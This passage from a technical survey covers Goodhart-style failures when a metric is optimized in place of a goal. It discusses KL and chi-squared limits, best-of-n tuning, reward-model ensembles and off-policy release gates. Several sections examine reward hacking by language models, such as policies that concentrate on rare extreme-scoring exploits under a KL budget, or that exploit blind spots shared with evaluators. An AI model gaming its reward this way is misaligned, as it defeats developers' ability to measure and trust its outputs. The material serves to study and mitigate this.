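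Under the power law, the average metric nearly doubles while the KL divergence approaches zero. Moving more probability to even higher scores can raise the average far more. For example, if the policy gives scores above a million a probability of one in 10,000, the average rises to about 151 at a KL divergence of only 0.003.

Kwa and colleagues prove this for any heavy-tailed base distribution. Some other distribution always has an average as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the base as small as one likes (theorem 1). If the base distribution is light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average, and the average approaches that of the base distribution as the divergence approaches zero (theorem 2).

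Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 from distributions of scores to language models. A language model adds one token at a time, with no outside randomness, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy can shift probability towards particular texts as Theorem 1 requires.

Theorem 2 also applies to the goal itself. If the goal is light-tailed under the base model, a policy whose KL divergence approaches zero therefore cannot achieve a higher average goal than the base model, even if its average metric grows without limit. This holds whether or not the gap is independent of the goal. The average goal can also fall if losses are heavy-tailed, because a policy can then add large losses while barely increasing its KL divergence.

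A stronger penalty does not solve the problem. The best possible value of the average metric minus β times the KL divergence is

β ln E[exp(M/β)],

where E denotes the average under the base model. If the metric is heavy-tailed, this is infinite for every β. Theorem 4 covers a favourable case, in which gap and goal are independent and light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit. The average goal of the optimal policy then grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

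The theorems prove that bad policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the metric and the KL divergence, which may still improve the goal. They are more worried about training with a fixed KL budget. Once the average metric is high, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay within that budget by letting the quality of ordinary answers decline. The two reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, so those models may not have this problem. A ceiling on the metric rules out infinite averages, but a ceiling of 10,000 would hardly change the table.

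### Chi-squared divergence and its limits

Chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio itself where KL divergence uses its logarithm:

χ² = Σ P²/Q − 1.

In the table, it rises from about 10 to 1,000 as the policy moves towards more extreme scores. A penalty on it therefore discourages the move that a KL penalty almost ignores. More generally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a policy can change the average of any quantity by at most

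σ√χ²,

where σ is the quantity's standard deviation under the base distribution. The Pareto distribution in the table has a standard deviation of 0.87, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can raise the average metric by no more than 0.87.

This protection disappears if the variance is infinite. Suppose the metric has a tail exponent of 1.5 and a mean of 3, and a policy raises the chance of a score above t to t^(−0.75). The chi-squared divergence stays at about 1 for every large t, but the extreme scores add 3t^(0.25) to the average metric, which is 30 when t is 10,000 and 300 when t is 100 million. The IT cost overruns discussed earlier, with an estimated tail exponent of 1.3, would also have infinite variance.

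The three limits thus require different things of the base distribution:

| Limit on the policy | When it also limits the average of a quantity |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | The quantity has a light tail |
| Chi-squared divergence | It has a finite variance (for a power law, a above 2) |
| Probability ratio, as in a quantilizer | It has a finite mean (for a power law, a above 1) |

A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, and a chi-squared divergence of 99. Another policy with the same KL divergence may be far more dangerous, because it can concentrate its changes on a few extreme options.

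### A guarantee from the correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues combine the chi-squared limit with the correlation between metric and goal. They call a metric a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the goal under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the metric achieves a lower average goal value than the base policy.

Their guarantee has a short derivation. Let M′ and G′ be the metric and the goal, both measured in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The part of the metric that the goal does not explain is M′ − ρG′. It has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − ρ² under the base policy, so another policy can raise its average to at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Subtracting this from the average of M′ and dividing by ρ gives

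average G′ ≥ (1/ρ) × (average M′ − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)).

The gap can depend on the goal in any way, provided both variances are finite and ρ is positive. Developers can also optimize the right-hand side without measuring the goal again, by maximizing the average metric minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The higher the correlation, the weaker the penalty needs to be.

The population with ten faulty options at −5 shows how conservative the guarantee is. Keeping the top fraction α gives a chi-squared divergence of 1/α − 1.

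| Options kept | α | Guaranteed average goal | Actual average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.89 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 1% | −0.20 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 0.1% | −5.13 | −5.00 |

The guarantee is highest when the system keeps about 10% of the options. Keeping 10% gives up some value, since the actual average peaks at 2.07 when the system keeps 2%. But when the system keeps only 0.1%, the metric fails, and the guarantee nearly equals the actual average.

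All of this assumes the decision-maker knows the true correlation. A random audit of 400 options would miss all ten faulty ones about two-thirds of the time. The metric would then appear to match the goal perfectly, and the formula would seem to permit any degree of selection.

### Experiments with policies that act over time

For a policy that acts repeatedly, it matters what the divergence compares. The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there. They prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a similar guarantee.

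Their simulated treatment of diabetes illustrates the difference. The metric puts too much weight on saving insulin, so the policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Its actions remain similar to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. In another simulation, self-driving cars try to raise average speed. They block the entry ramps, which speeds up traffic already on the motorway but leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely.

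Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in five environments. The table shows the median goal value over five training runs at the penalty strength that worked best. Higher values are better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
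| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its base policy. Adding a chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave better results than the base policy in all five cases, although the improvement in the pandemic simulation was only a small part of what was possible.

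Much of the advantage over the usual penalty came from measuring occupancy rather than actions. In the glucose simulation, a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9, almost as good as the chi-squared penalty. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on the situations reached scored −10.24, the best result of any penalty. The type of divergence mattered more for the tomato-watering robot, where KL on occupancy scored only 6.86. For chatbots that give a single answer, measuring occupancy is equivalent to measuring actions. There, the chi-squared and KL penalties differed by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs.

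Choosing the best penalty strength required measurements of the goal, and a developer may have only a few. The experiments also didn't vary how heavy the gap's tail was, so they support the general approach more strongly than its use against extreme gaps.

### Choosing n from a sample of goal scores

Best-of-n selection, which picks the top-scoring answer from n candidates, makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, so the expected harm is at most n times the base model's. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same bound. In recent work on language models, researchers try to find the n that gives the highest average goal value.

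The calculation depends only on how the metric ranks the answers. Let u be the share of the base model's answers that score below a given answer, and let Q(u) be the average goal of answers at that rank. The highest of n random ranks has density nu^(n−1), so the average goal of the chosen answer is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

Suppose Q(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. The average goal then rises with rank up to about the 95th percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The integral is

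V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100).

It gives 0.49 for a single answer, a maximum of 0.82 at n = 10, 0.49 again at n = 100 and 0.09 at n = 1,000.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds such a peak from a sample of answers scored on both the metric and the goal. HedgeTune converts the metric scores into ranks and solves numerically for the n at which V(n) stops rising. A developer could get the goal scores from a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use.

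HedgeTune can also tune a gentler method, soft best-of-n, which samples one of the n answers with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A λ near zero makes the answers almost equally likely to be chosen, and a very large λ turns the method into ordinary best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues first tried this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, deliberately reversing the metric's ranking at the top. With the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more of the goal than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They then trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Tuning avoided the decline in cases where the goal rose and then fell with harder selection, but in cases where the goal fell from the start, the best policy was not to select at all.

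Their theorem that V(n) has at most one turning point is too broad. In a very large population where one score in 1,000 is 10 points too high, the average goal peaks at about 2.3 near n = 140. It falls to about 0.9 near n = 2,700, then climbs to 2.5 by n = 100,000 because the system is by then choosing the best of many overrated options. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove instead that V(n) cannot have more turning points than Q(u). This guarantees a single peak if the average goal rises and then falls just once as the rank increases.

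### Checking the top of the ranking

Gui and colleagues also quantify how much of the ranking a given n depends on. If two metrics differ only in the top share δ of their rankings, their values of V(n) differ by at most

(range of the goal) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ).

A fault confined to the top 1 in 10,000 answers can change the average result by at most 0.3% of the goal's range when n, the number of answers per prompt, is 32, but by up to 63% when n is 10,000. A small n therefore gives good protection against very rare faults. For the same reason, a successful test at n = 32 is no evidence that n = 1,000 would be safe.

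Their simulations with Student t gaps show the same dependence on n. With tail exponents between 2.5 and 6, the average goal value began to fall before n = 512 at all six correlations they tried. With an exponent of 30, it was still rising at 512, although theory predicts an eventual decline. In a different simulation, where the gaps were normally distributed but larger for worse answers, best-of-n could end up doing worse than random choice. One metric that failed this way still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

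Gui and colleagues detect such failures by measuring the tail excess, the average goal value of the highest-scoring answers minus the average over all answers. A negative value means that the top answers are worse, on average, than a random draw. They measured it on public data with 13 reward models and five tasks, including mathematics, science questions and programming. Each prompt had 32 answers whose correctness was known.

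Only six of the 65 combinations of model and task had a negative tail excess in the top eighth of answers, and all six were in programming. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. These results suggest that failure at small n was uncommon on these tasks but could be severe.

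Gui and colleagues used half of the data to find negative tail excesses and choose a maximum n, then measured the effect on the other half. Capping n this way raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points across all 65. Soft best-of-n did almost as well, with gains of 9.2 and 0.7 points.

Tail excess scored 0.983 at identifying where a cap would help, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary ranking accuracy over all answers scored 0.972, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Both measures are good predictors, but checking the top answers also indicates which values of n are at risk.

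The way developers use a reward model can also cause the fault. On 500 mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model Tulu-3 8B peaked at n = 64 when the model received each question with its answer. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. Masking the question but keeping the usual conversation format largely removed the decline, so the change of format may have mattered more than the missing question.

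### Choosing n from the scores alone

Collecting goal scores can be expensive, so other methods are designed to infer a safe n from the metric. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies questions whose answers are either correct or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

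If scores are normally distributed, the highest of n is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Correct answers may have a higher mean score, μ_c, while wrong answers have a larger standard deviation, σ_w. The correct answers then win at small n, but the wrong ones catch up at about

n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Suppose that correct answers score 1 point higher than wrong answers on average, and that the correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.4, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at n = 23. If their standard deviation is 1.2, this happens only at about n = 268,000. A small error in the estimated spread can therefore make an unsafe n look safe.

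This is another failure without heavy tails, caused by a gap that depends on the goal. Accuracy can instead fall at first and then improve if wrong answers have higher scores on average but correct answers have the heavier upper tail.

Yano and colleagues turn the formula into a stopping rule that doesn't require anyone to check the answers. As the model generates candidates, the rule fits two normal distributions to their scores and treats the group with the higher mean as correct. Once there are at least 32 candidates, it stops generation if the other group has the larger spread and the estimated crossing point has passed.

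The rule was tested on reward-model scores for 10,000 answers from each pairing of a problem with a language model, 2,878 pairings in all. For RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the reward model that failed especially often, the rule improved accuracy and saved computation on the data sets where the accuracy of best-of-n eventually declined. Stopping early brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising.

The weak point of Yano and colleagues' rule is its assumption that high-scoring answers tend to be correct. If one group consists of polished but wrong answers, the rule may treat them as the correct ones and continue. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of scores in the upper tail, taken alone, predicted the need for a cap worse than guessing, at 0.355. Yano and colleagues use more of the distribution, so this result doesn't refute their rule, but it shows that scores may say little about which answers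 are correct.

Best-of-Tails, which Hsu, Lei and Chen proposed in 2026, also relies on scores. According to Gui and colleagues, it uses a Hill estimate of the metric's tail to decide how hard to select, ranging from strong selection when the tail is light to a more cautious rule when it is heavy, with intermediate settings. Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy tail need not be bad if it comes from correct answers. The Hill estimate is also imprecise in small samples, so a few dozen candidates may not be enough to choose the right setting. Gui and colleagues lacked the data for a controlled comparison between Best-of-Tails and their own cap.

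### Limiting an agent's capability

The same problem arises for an agent that plans its own actions, since a more capable agent can find more extreme ways to raise its metric. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, examines agents that judge policies only by their outcomes. Its main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true goal that a metric must contain if a fully capable agent is to maximize it safely:

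bits ≥ D/p.

Here p is the highest average probability with which the agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips. For one coin, the probability of heads is the lowest acceptable goal value. For the other, it is the average goal value from maximizing the best metric chosen without knowledge of the goal, plus half a standard deviation.

If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p equal to one in a million, the metric needs at least 2.3 million bits. One human comparison between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. The paper gets far larger amounts by supposing that specifying a single safe outcome could take terabytes. The theorem also assumes that the goal values of different outcomes are unrelated. An extension lets the agent generalize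 within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

Limiting capability can make a much less informative metric useful. In the paper's model, the agent starts from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. It then maximizes λ times the average metric minus the KL divergence from that starting point, so a smaller λ means less optimization. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that, however tight the limit on the metric's information, some metric and some λ produce better average results on the goal than the starting point. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others.

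The KL penalty works here because the model has a finite number of policies and outcomes, so the metric's tail is bounded. The proof shows that a suitable metric and λ exist, but not how to find them. A developer would still have to increase λ gradually and measure the goal along the way.

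## Making the metric less vulnerable to extreme gaps

A decision-maker can change the metric instead of limiting selection, by combining several metrics, bounding the scores, or adding better measurements. Each approach has its own drawbacks.

### Mean, median and minimum

Suppose five metrics score the same three options. One metric scores option A 100 points too high, and one scores option C 100 points too low. All the other gaps are 2 points or less.

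| Option | Goal | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8, 9, 11, 12, 110 | 30 | 11 | 8 |
| B | 20 | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| C | 30 | −70, 28, 29, 31, 32 | 10 | 29 | −70 |

The mean ranks the options in exactly the wrong order. Option A doesn't distort the minimum, but the minimum puts the best option last. Only the median ranks them correctly, because one wrong score cannot move it past the scores next to it.

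Averaging shrinks ordinary errors. The mean of five independent, equally variable gaps has a standard deviation 1/√5, or about 45%, as large as a single gap's. But as El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out, an average is as heavy-tailed as its heaviest-tailed member. If the gaps follow a power law with tail exponent a, the mean of five exceeds a large value x mainly when one gap exceeds 5x. For any one gap, this is 5^a times rarer than exceeding x, but there are five gaps, so extreme errors become 5^(a−1) times rarer. If a = 3, they become 25 times rarer, but the tail exponent is still 3. If a is below 1, averaging makes extreme errors more common.

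The median exceeds x only if at least three gaps do, which triples the exponent. The minimum requires all five.

| Rule | Spread with normal gaps (one metric = 1) | Tail exponent for overestimates, if each metric has a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.45 | 3 |
| Median | 0.54 | 9 |
| Minimum | 0.67 | 15 |

Better protection against huge overestimates therefore means losing some precision in ordinary cases. The minimum is also very sensitive to underestimates, since a good option gets a low score if any one metric underrates it.

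Whether averaging helps depends on the size of the extreme gaps. In the earlier population of 10,000 options, suppose that each of five metrics overrates a different ten. If the errors are 10 points, averaging reduces them to 2, and the average goal of the top ten rises from 0 with one metric to about 2.7 with the mean. If the errors are 100 points, the mean overrates 50 options by 20 points, and these fill the top 50 places. A system that keeps 50 options would get an average goal of 2.4 using a single metric and 0 using the mean. The median of the five metrics equals the goal in both cases.

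The median suits metrics that measure the same thing. If an answer scores 9 for accuracy, 9 for clarity and 1 for safety, the median is 9, which hides the safety failure that the minimum would show.

### Median-of-means

When a decision-maker can measure each option many times, they can use median-of-means, which splits the measurements into groups at random, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. Suppose 14 users rate an item 10 and one rates it 110. The overall mean is 16.7. If the ratings are split into five groups of three, four groups average 10 and one averages 43, so the median-of-means is 10.

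The method comes with a guarantee. Suppose there are n independent measurements with standard deviation σ, in k equal groups. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group average has at most a one-in-four chance of missing the long-run average by more than

2σ√(k/n).

The median misses by more than this only if at least half of the groups do, and the chance of that is at most e^(−k/8). A failure chance of one in a million requires k = 111, which limits the error to about 21σ/√n. For the plain mean, Chebyshev's inequality alone guarantees only 1,000σ/√n at the same failure chance. Such small failure chances matter when a system ranks a million options, because a large measurement error in any one of them can put that option at the top.

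The guarantee requires a finite variance (a tail exponent above 2) and many measurements. With five groups, the bound on the failure chance is 54%, so the guarantee is almost useless for a handful of metrics. The long-run average equals the goal only if the gaps average zero. If most users like a misleading headline, more ratings will not correct its score.

### Caps, and goals with rare huge values

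A cap replaces every score above a chosen level with that level. In the population where ten scores are 10 points too high, a cap of 2.37 makes the overrated options tie with the 90 best of the others. Picking ten of these 100 at random gives an average goal of 2.43, the same as keeping the top 1%. This cap is another way to limit selection, and the system can no longer distinguish excellent options from good ones.

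Capping scores is more useful before averaging than after. If the assessor limits every score in the first table to between 0 and 30, the means of A, B and C become 14, 20 and 23.4, which ranks them correctly.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case, but the bound must apply to each answer. If every score is capped at 1, an exploit used in one answer in 10,000 adds at most 0.0001 to the average. Capping only the average does not prevent the exploit, because the policy can still reach the cap with a few extreme answers.

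Caps do harm when the goal itself has rare huge values, as financial returns can. Suppose that of 100 equal investments, one returns 100 times the stake, ten return five times the stake and the other 89 return nothing. Together they return 1.5 times the money invested. With returns capped at 10 times the stake, the measured average is only 0.6, so this profitable fund looks worse than one that returns 1.1 times every stake. The median also misses the big success, because most of the investments return nothing. Median-of-means with five groups misses it too, because only one group contains it. A floor under the scores can hide rare huge losses in the same way.

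When the goal has the heavier tail, most of the highest scores are genuine, and a cap discards the most valuable information. An assessor who can't tell which tail is heavier could instead audit every option that scores above the cap. Few options exceed a high cap, so measuring the goal for all of them may be feasible.

### Bounded rewards in training

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of modifying a reward before training a language model on it. Their preferred method takes the difference x between an answer's score and a reference answer's score, and converts it to

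1/(1 + e^(−x)).

An answer 2 points better than the reference gets 0.88, and one 4 points better gets 0.98. No answer can get more than 1, so an exploit that adds 100 points gains almost nothing over the 4-point answer.

They trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B with each method, and a larger language model compared Gemma2-2B's answers from before and after this training. The table shows how often the new answers won on one benchmark, adjusted for length. A rate of 50% means no improvement.

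| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Five reward models merged by averaging their weights | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| The formula above | 70.8% |

Clipping also bounds the reward, but it failed, so a bound is not enough by itself. It may have failed because the clipping limits rose with the model's average score, although the rescaling method's limits moved too. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced the damage.

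The formula mainly made training more stable. Fu and colleagues report little improvement in the best win rate reached during training, but developers had much more time to stop training before performance collapsed. On another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, training did not collapse even without the formula. The formula also helped less with a training method that doesn't use a separate network to estimate future reward, so some of the gain probably came from making that network easier to train. The experiment did not measure the tail of the gap between metric and goal.

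### Marking down unfamiliar options

Pessimistic scoring subtracts a penalty from the metric where the metric is likely to be unreliable. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they used its error as the penalty.

They tested this with best-of-n selection on three sets of problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

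| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. The penalty had itself become a metric, which favours familiar-looking answers in the expected format. That works when correct answers look typical, but it would mark down an original solution or an honest claimant with unusual circumstances.

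### Choosing the metric at random

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping people uncertain about which of several metrics will count. For someone who maximizes their expected score, a random choice of metric has much the same effect as an average of the metrics. The random choice also means the system has to compute only one metric per option.

This protects against people who tailor their options to a known metric. If a trick lets someone reach the pass mark on only one of five metrics, it works one time in five, so it is worthwhile only if passing is worth more than five times the effort the trick takes. Without a pass mark or a cap, the protection is weaker, since a gain of 100 points on one metric is still worth 20 points on average.

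Choosing a metric at random does not prevent unintentional errors. If each of five metrics overrates a different ten options by 100 points, whichever metric is drawn will put ten overrated options at the top. Identical cases may also get different results, which a benefits office would find hard to justify.

### Paying for better measurements

El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open how much to spend on a better metric. In the population with ten scores 10 points too high, a system that needs ten options could audit the top 100 and keep the ten with the highest goal values. This would raise the average goal value of the chosen options from 0 to 3.37, the same as with a perfect metric. The total gain is about 34 units of the goal for 100 audits, so the audits are worthwhile if each costs less than 0.34 units. The method fails if there are enough overrated options to fill the top 100.

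Developers can also spend money on a more detailed metric. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys reward models that score several aspects of an answer separately or judge each step of a solution. With these models, a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning no longer earns full marks. They need more detailed training data, and developers who combine the separate scores into one number must again choose whether to use the mean, the minimum or another rule.

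### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often combine several reward models into an ensemble. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical case for averaging them. If the average is close enough to the true reward on the base model's answers, the gain from training carries over to the true reward. The paper also derives how fast the average converges as models from separate training runs are added. Adding models does not remove errors they all share. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) more cautiously uses the lowest estimate in the ensemble. Ensembles often take more resources to train or run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes.

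Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging. If the gaps of J equally accurate judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are worth only

J/(1 + (J − 1)r)

independent ones. In one of their tests, four judge models were worth about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be higher, because another model's score stood in for the goal, and its errors look like errors that all the judges share.

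In a second test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting by their mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, selecting by their minimum score gave 10.8%, and using the best single judge gave 7.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 36.7%. The differences between these rules could be due to chance, but the full ensemble beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The test did not include the median and covered only one task and one very weak answer-writing model, so it provides little evidence about which rule copes best with extreme gaps.

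### Testing for shared blind spots

If all five metrics overrate an option by 100 points, so do their mean, median and minimum. This can easily happen when developers train several reward models on similar data. Wang and colleagues warn that the evaluator and the policy often come to share blind spots, even when developers keep updating the evaluator during training.

Agreement among the metrics cannot rule out a shared error. If five judges all give an answer 8, they may be right, or the answer may be worth 2 and all five may be off by 6. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, so an assessor needs an outside measure of the goal.

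An audit sample can be used to test whether the metrics fail independently. The assessor calculates every metric's gap for each audited option and checks whether the large gaps fall on the same options. Suppose the assessor audits 1,000 options at random and counts a gap as large if it is among the top 2% for its metric. If the five metrics fail independently, the expected number of options with large gaps on three or more metrics is only about 0.08. Finding even two would be strong evidence of a shared blind spot, in which case the median would offer much less protection than its exponent implies.

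The ordinary correlation between gaps is a poor substitute for this count. Suppose two metrics have independent gaps with a standard deviation of 1, except that both also overrate the same option, one in 10,000, by 10 points. The correlation between their gaps is only about 0.01, yet that option will almost certainly rank first.

Random audits would usually miss such a rare fault, so the sample should again include the options with the highest combined scores. Selection favours options that several metrics overrate, so large gaps will coincide among them more often than they would by chance. The audit should therefore judge these options by whether their goal values are low.

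The auditor must also detect the flaws that the metrics miss. Afrin and Shihab compared two models from different families as outside measures of quality, and the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions. When auditors disagree this much, the size of the measured gap depends heavily on which one the assessor chooses.

If the large gaps do coincide, adding more metrics of the same kind won't help much. A metric based on different evidence is more promising. HMRC's payroll check was useful because payroll records still show a person's wages when the travel data misses their ferry crossing.

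## Testing, releasing in stages and stopping

A policy that passes its audits still has to work on real cases. Before using the policy, the decision-maker can estimate from records of past decisions how it would have performed. They can then try it on a small number of live cases and expand its use if it performs well.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates the average outcome of a new policy from what happened under an old one. The standard method, importance weighting, gives each recorded case a weight: the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the old policy's probability of taking it. The estimate is

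(1/n) × Σ wᵢyᵢ,

where n is the number of records, wᵢ is the weight of case i and yᵢ is its outcome. An audit that samples the top scores more heavily makes the same kind of correction.

Suppose a lender used to offer a payment holiday to a random 1% of late payers and now wants to offer one to all of them. Among 1,000 records, about ten people got the holiday. The estimated repayment rate under the new policy depends only on those ten, because each gets a weight of 100 and the other 990 get a weight of zero. If eight of the ten later repaid, the estimate is 80%.

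Chance can also push the estimated repayment rate above 100%. If 13 people had got the holiday and 12 of them had repaid, the estimate would be 120%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n gives 12/13, or 92%. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) builds on this version of the estimate.

Neither version works for actions that the old policy never took. Old records also can't show how people would react to the new policy, so feedback effects can't be observed until release.

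### Why the weights have heavy tails

The weights can follow a power law even when both policies are light-tailed. Suppose a policy sets the size of a loan, and loan sizes under both policies follow exponential distributions. If the new policy's average loan is r times the old one's, the weight of a loan of size x, measured in units of the old average, is

(1/r) × e^(x(1 − 1/r)).

The weight grows exponentially with x, while large loans become exponentially rare in the old records, so the weights follow an exact power law with tail exponent r/(r − 1). If the average loan rises by half, the exponent is 3. If it doubles, the exponent is 2 and the variance of the weights is infinite. If it triples, the exponent is 1.5.

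Long sequences of decisions cause a similar problem because the weights of the steps multiply. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by coin flip at each of 20 steps, and the new policy picks the first action 90% of the time. A sequence with the first action at every step has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. The new policy would produce it in 12% of cases, while the old policy produced it about once in a million. A log of 10,000 cases has a 99% chance of not containing it, so if the sequence does harm, the evaluation will almost certainly miss it.

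When outcomes are bounded, any heavy tail in the weighted outcomes comes from the weights, as *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) points out. If the outcomes are heavy-tailed too, confidence intervals can become unreasonably wide, according to *Robust Offline Reinforcement learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023).

An off-policy estimate is therefore a metric whose gap from the true value may be heavy-tailed. A developer who estimates the value of 1,000 candidate policies and picks the highest may pick one whose estimate is high only because it happened to include a single large weight. Kuzborskij and colleagues instead choose among policies using a lower bound on each policy's value, so a policy with a high but very uncertain estimate loses its advantage.

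### Turning the estimate into a pass mark

Decision-makers can also use a lower bound on a policy's value to decide whether to release it. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the task as finding a bound that is correct with a confidence level chosen in advance. The decision-maker could then release the policy only if this bound is above the current policy's value. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls off-policy evaluation a natural deployment gate for this reason, and treats a wide interval as a sign that the data can't support a confident claim.

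Heavy-tailed weights make it hard to get a useful bound, but capping can help. If outcomes are never negative, replacing every weighted outcome above some level c with c can only lower the average. A lower bound on the capped average is therefore still a valid lower bound on the policy's value. With n records, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of

capped average − c × √(ln 20 / 2n).

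In the loan example with the average tripled, suppose that 90% of loans turn out well whatever their size. With 10,000 records and a cap of 10, chosen before looking at the data, the capped average is about 0.79 and the margin is 0.12. The lower bound is 0.67, which is well below the true value of 0.90 but still informative. Without a cap, the values have no maximum, so the inequality gives no bound.

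*High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) warns that the same capping can't simply be used for upper bounds. A decision-maker who wants to limit harm needs an upper bound on it, and capping understates the largest harms.

If harm per case has a known maximum, the decision-maker can get around this by finding a lower bound on the harm avoided, which is never negative. In the loan example, if at least 67% of loans turn out well, at most 33% turn out badly. But the true figure is 10%, so the bound is loose, and a failure that affects one loan in 1,000 would be too small to detect within the margin. Cutting the margin to 0.1 percentage points with the same cap would take about 150 million records. Off-policy evaluation can reject a policy that is clearly bad on average, but with ordinary amounts of data it can hardly rule out rare disasters.

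### Setting a limit for the worst cases

Two policies can also have the same average loss when one has frequent small losses and the other has rare large ones. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, can distinguish them. Suppose policy A loses £100 in 5% of cases and policy B loses £5,000 in one case in 1,000. Both lose £5 on average. In the worst 1% of cases, however, A's average loss is £100 and B's is £500. In the worst 0.1%, B's is £5,000.

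Most off-policy methods estimate only the expected outcome, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the new policy's whole distribution of outcomes from old records, then calculates CVaR and other risk measures from it. Its error guarantees cover all these measures at once, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

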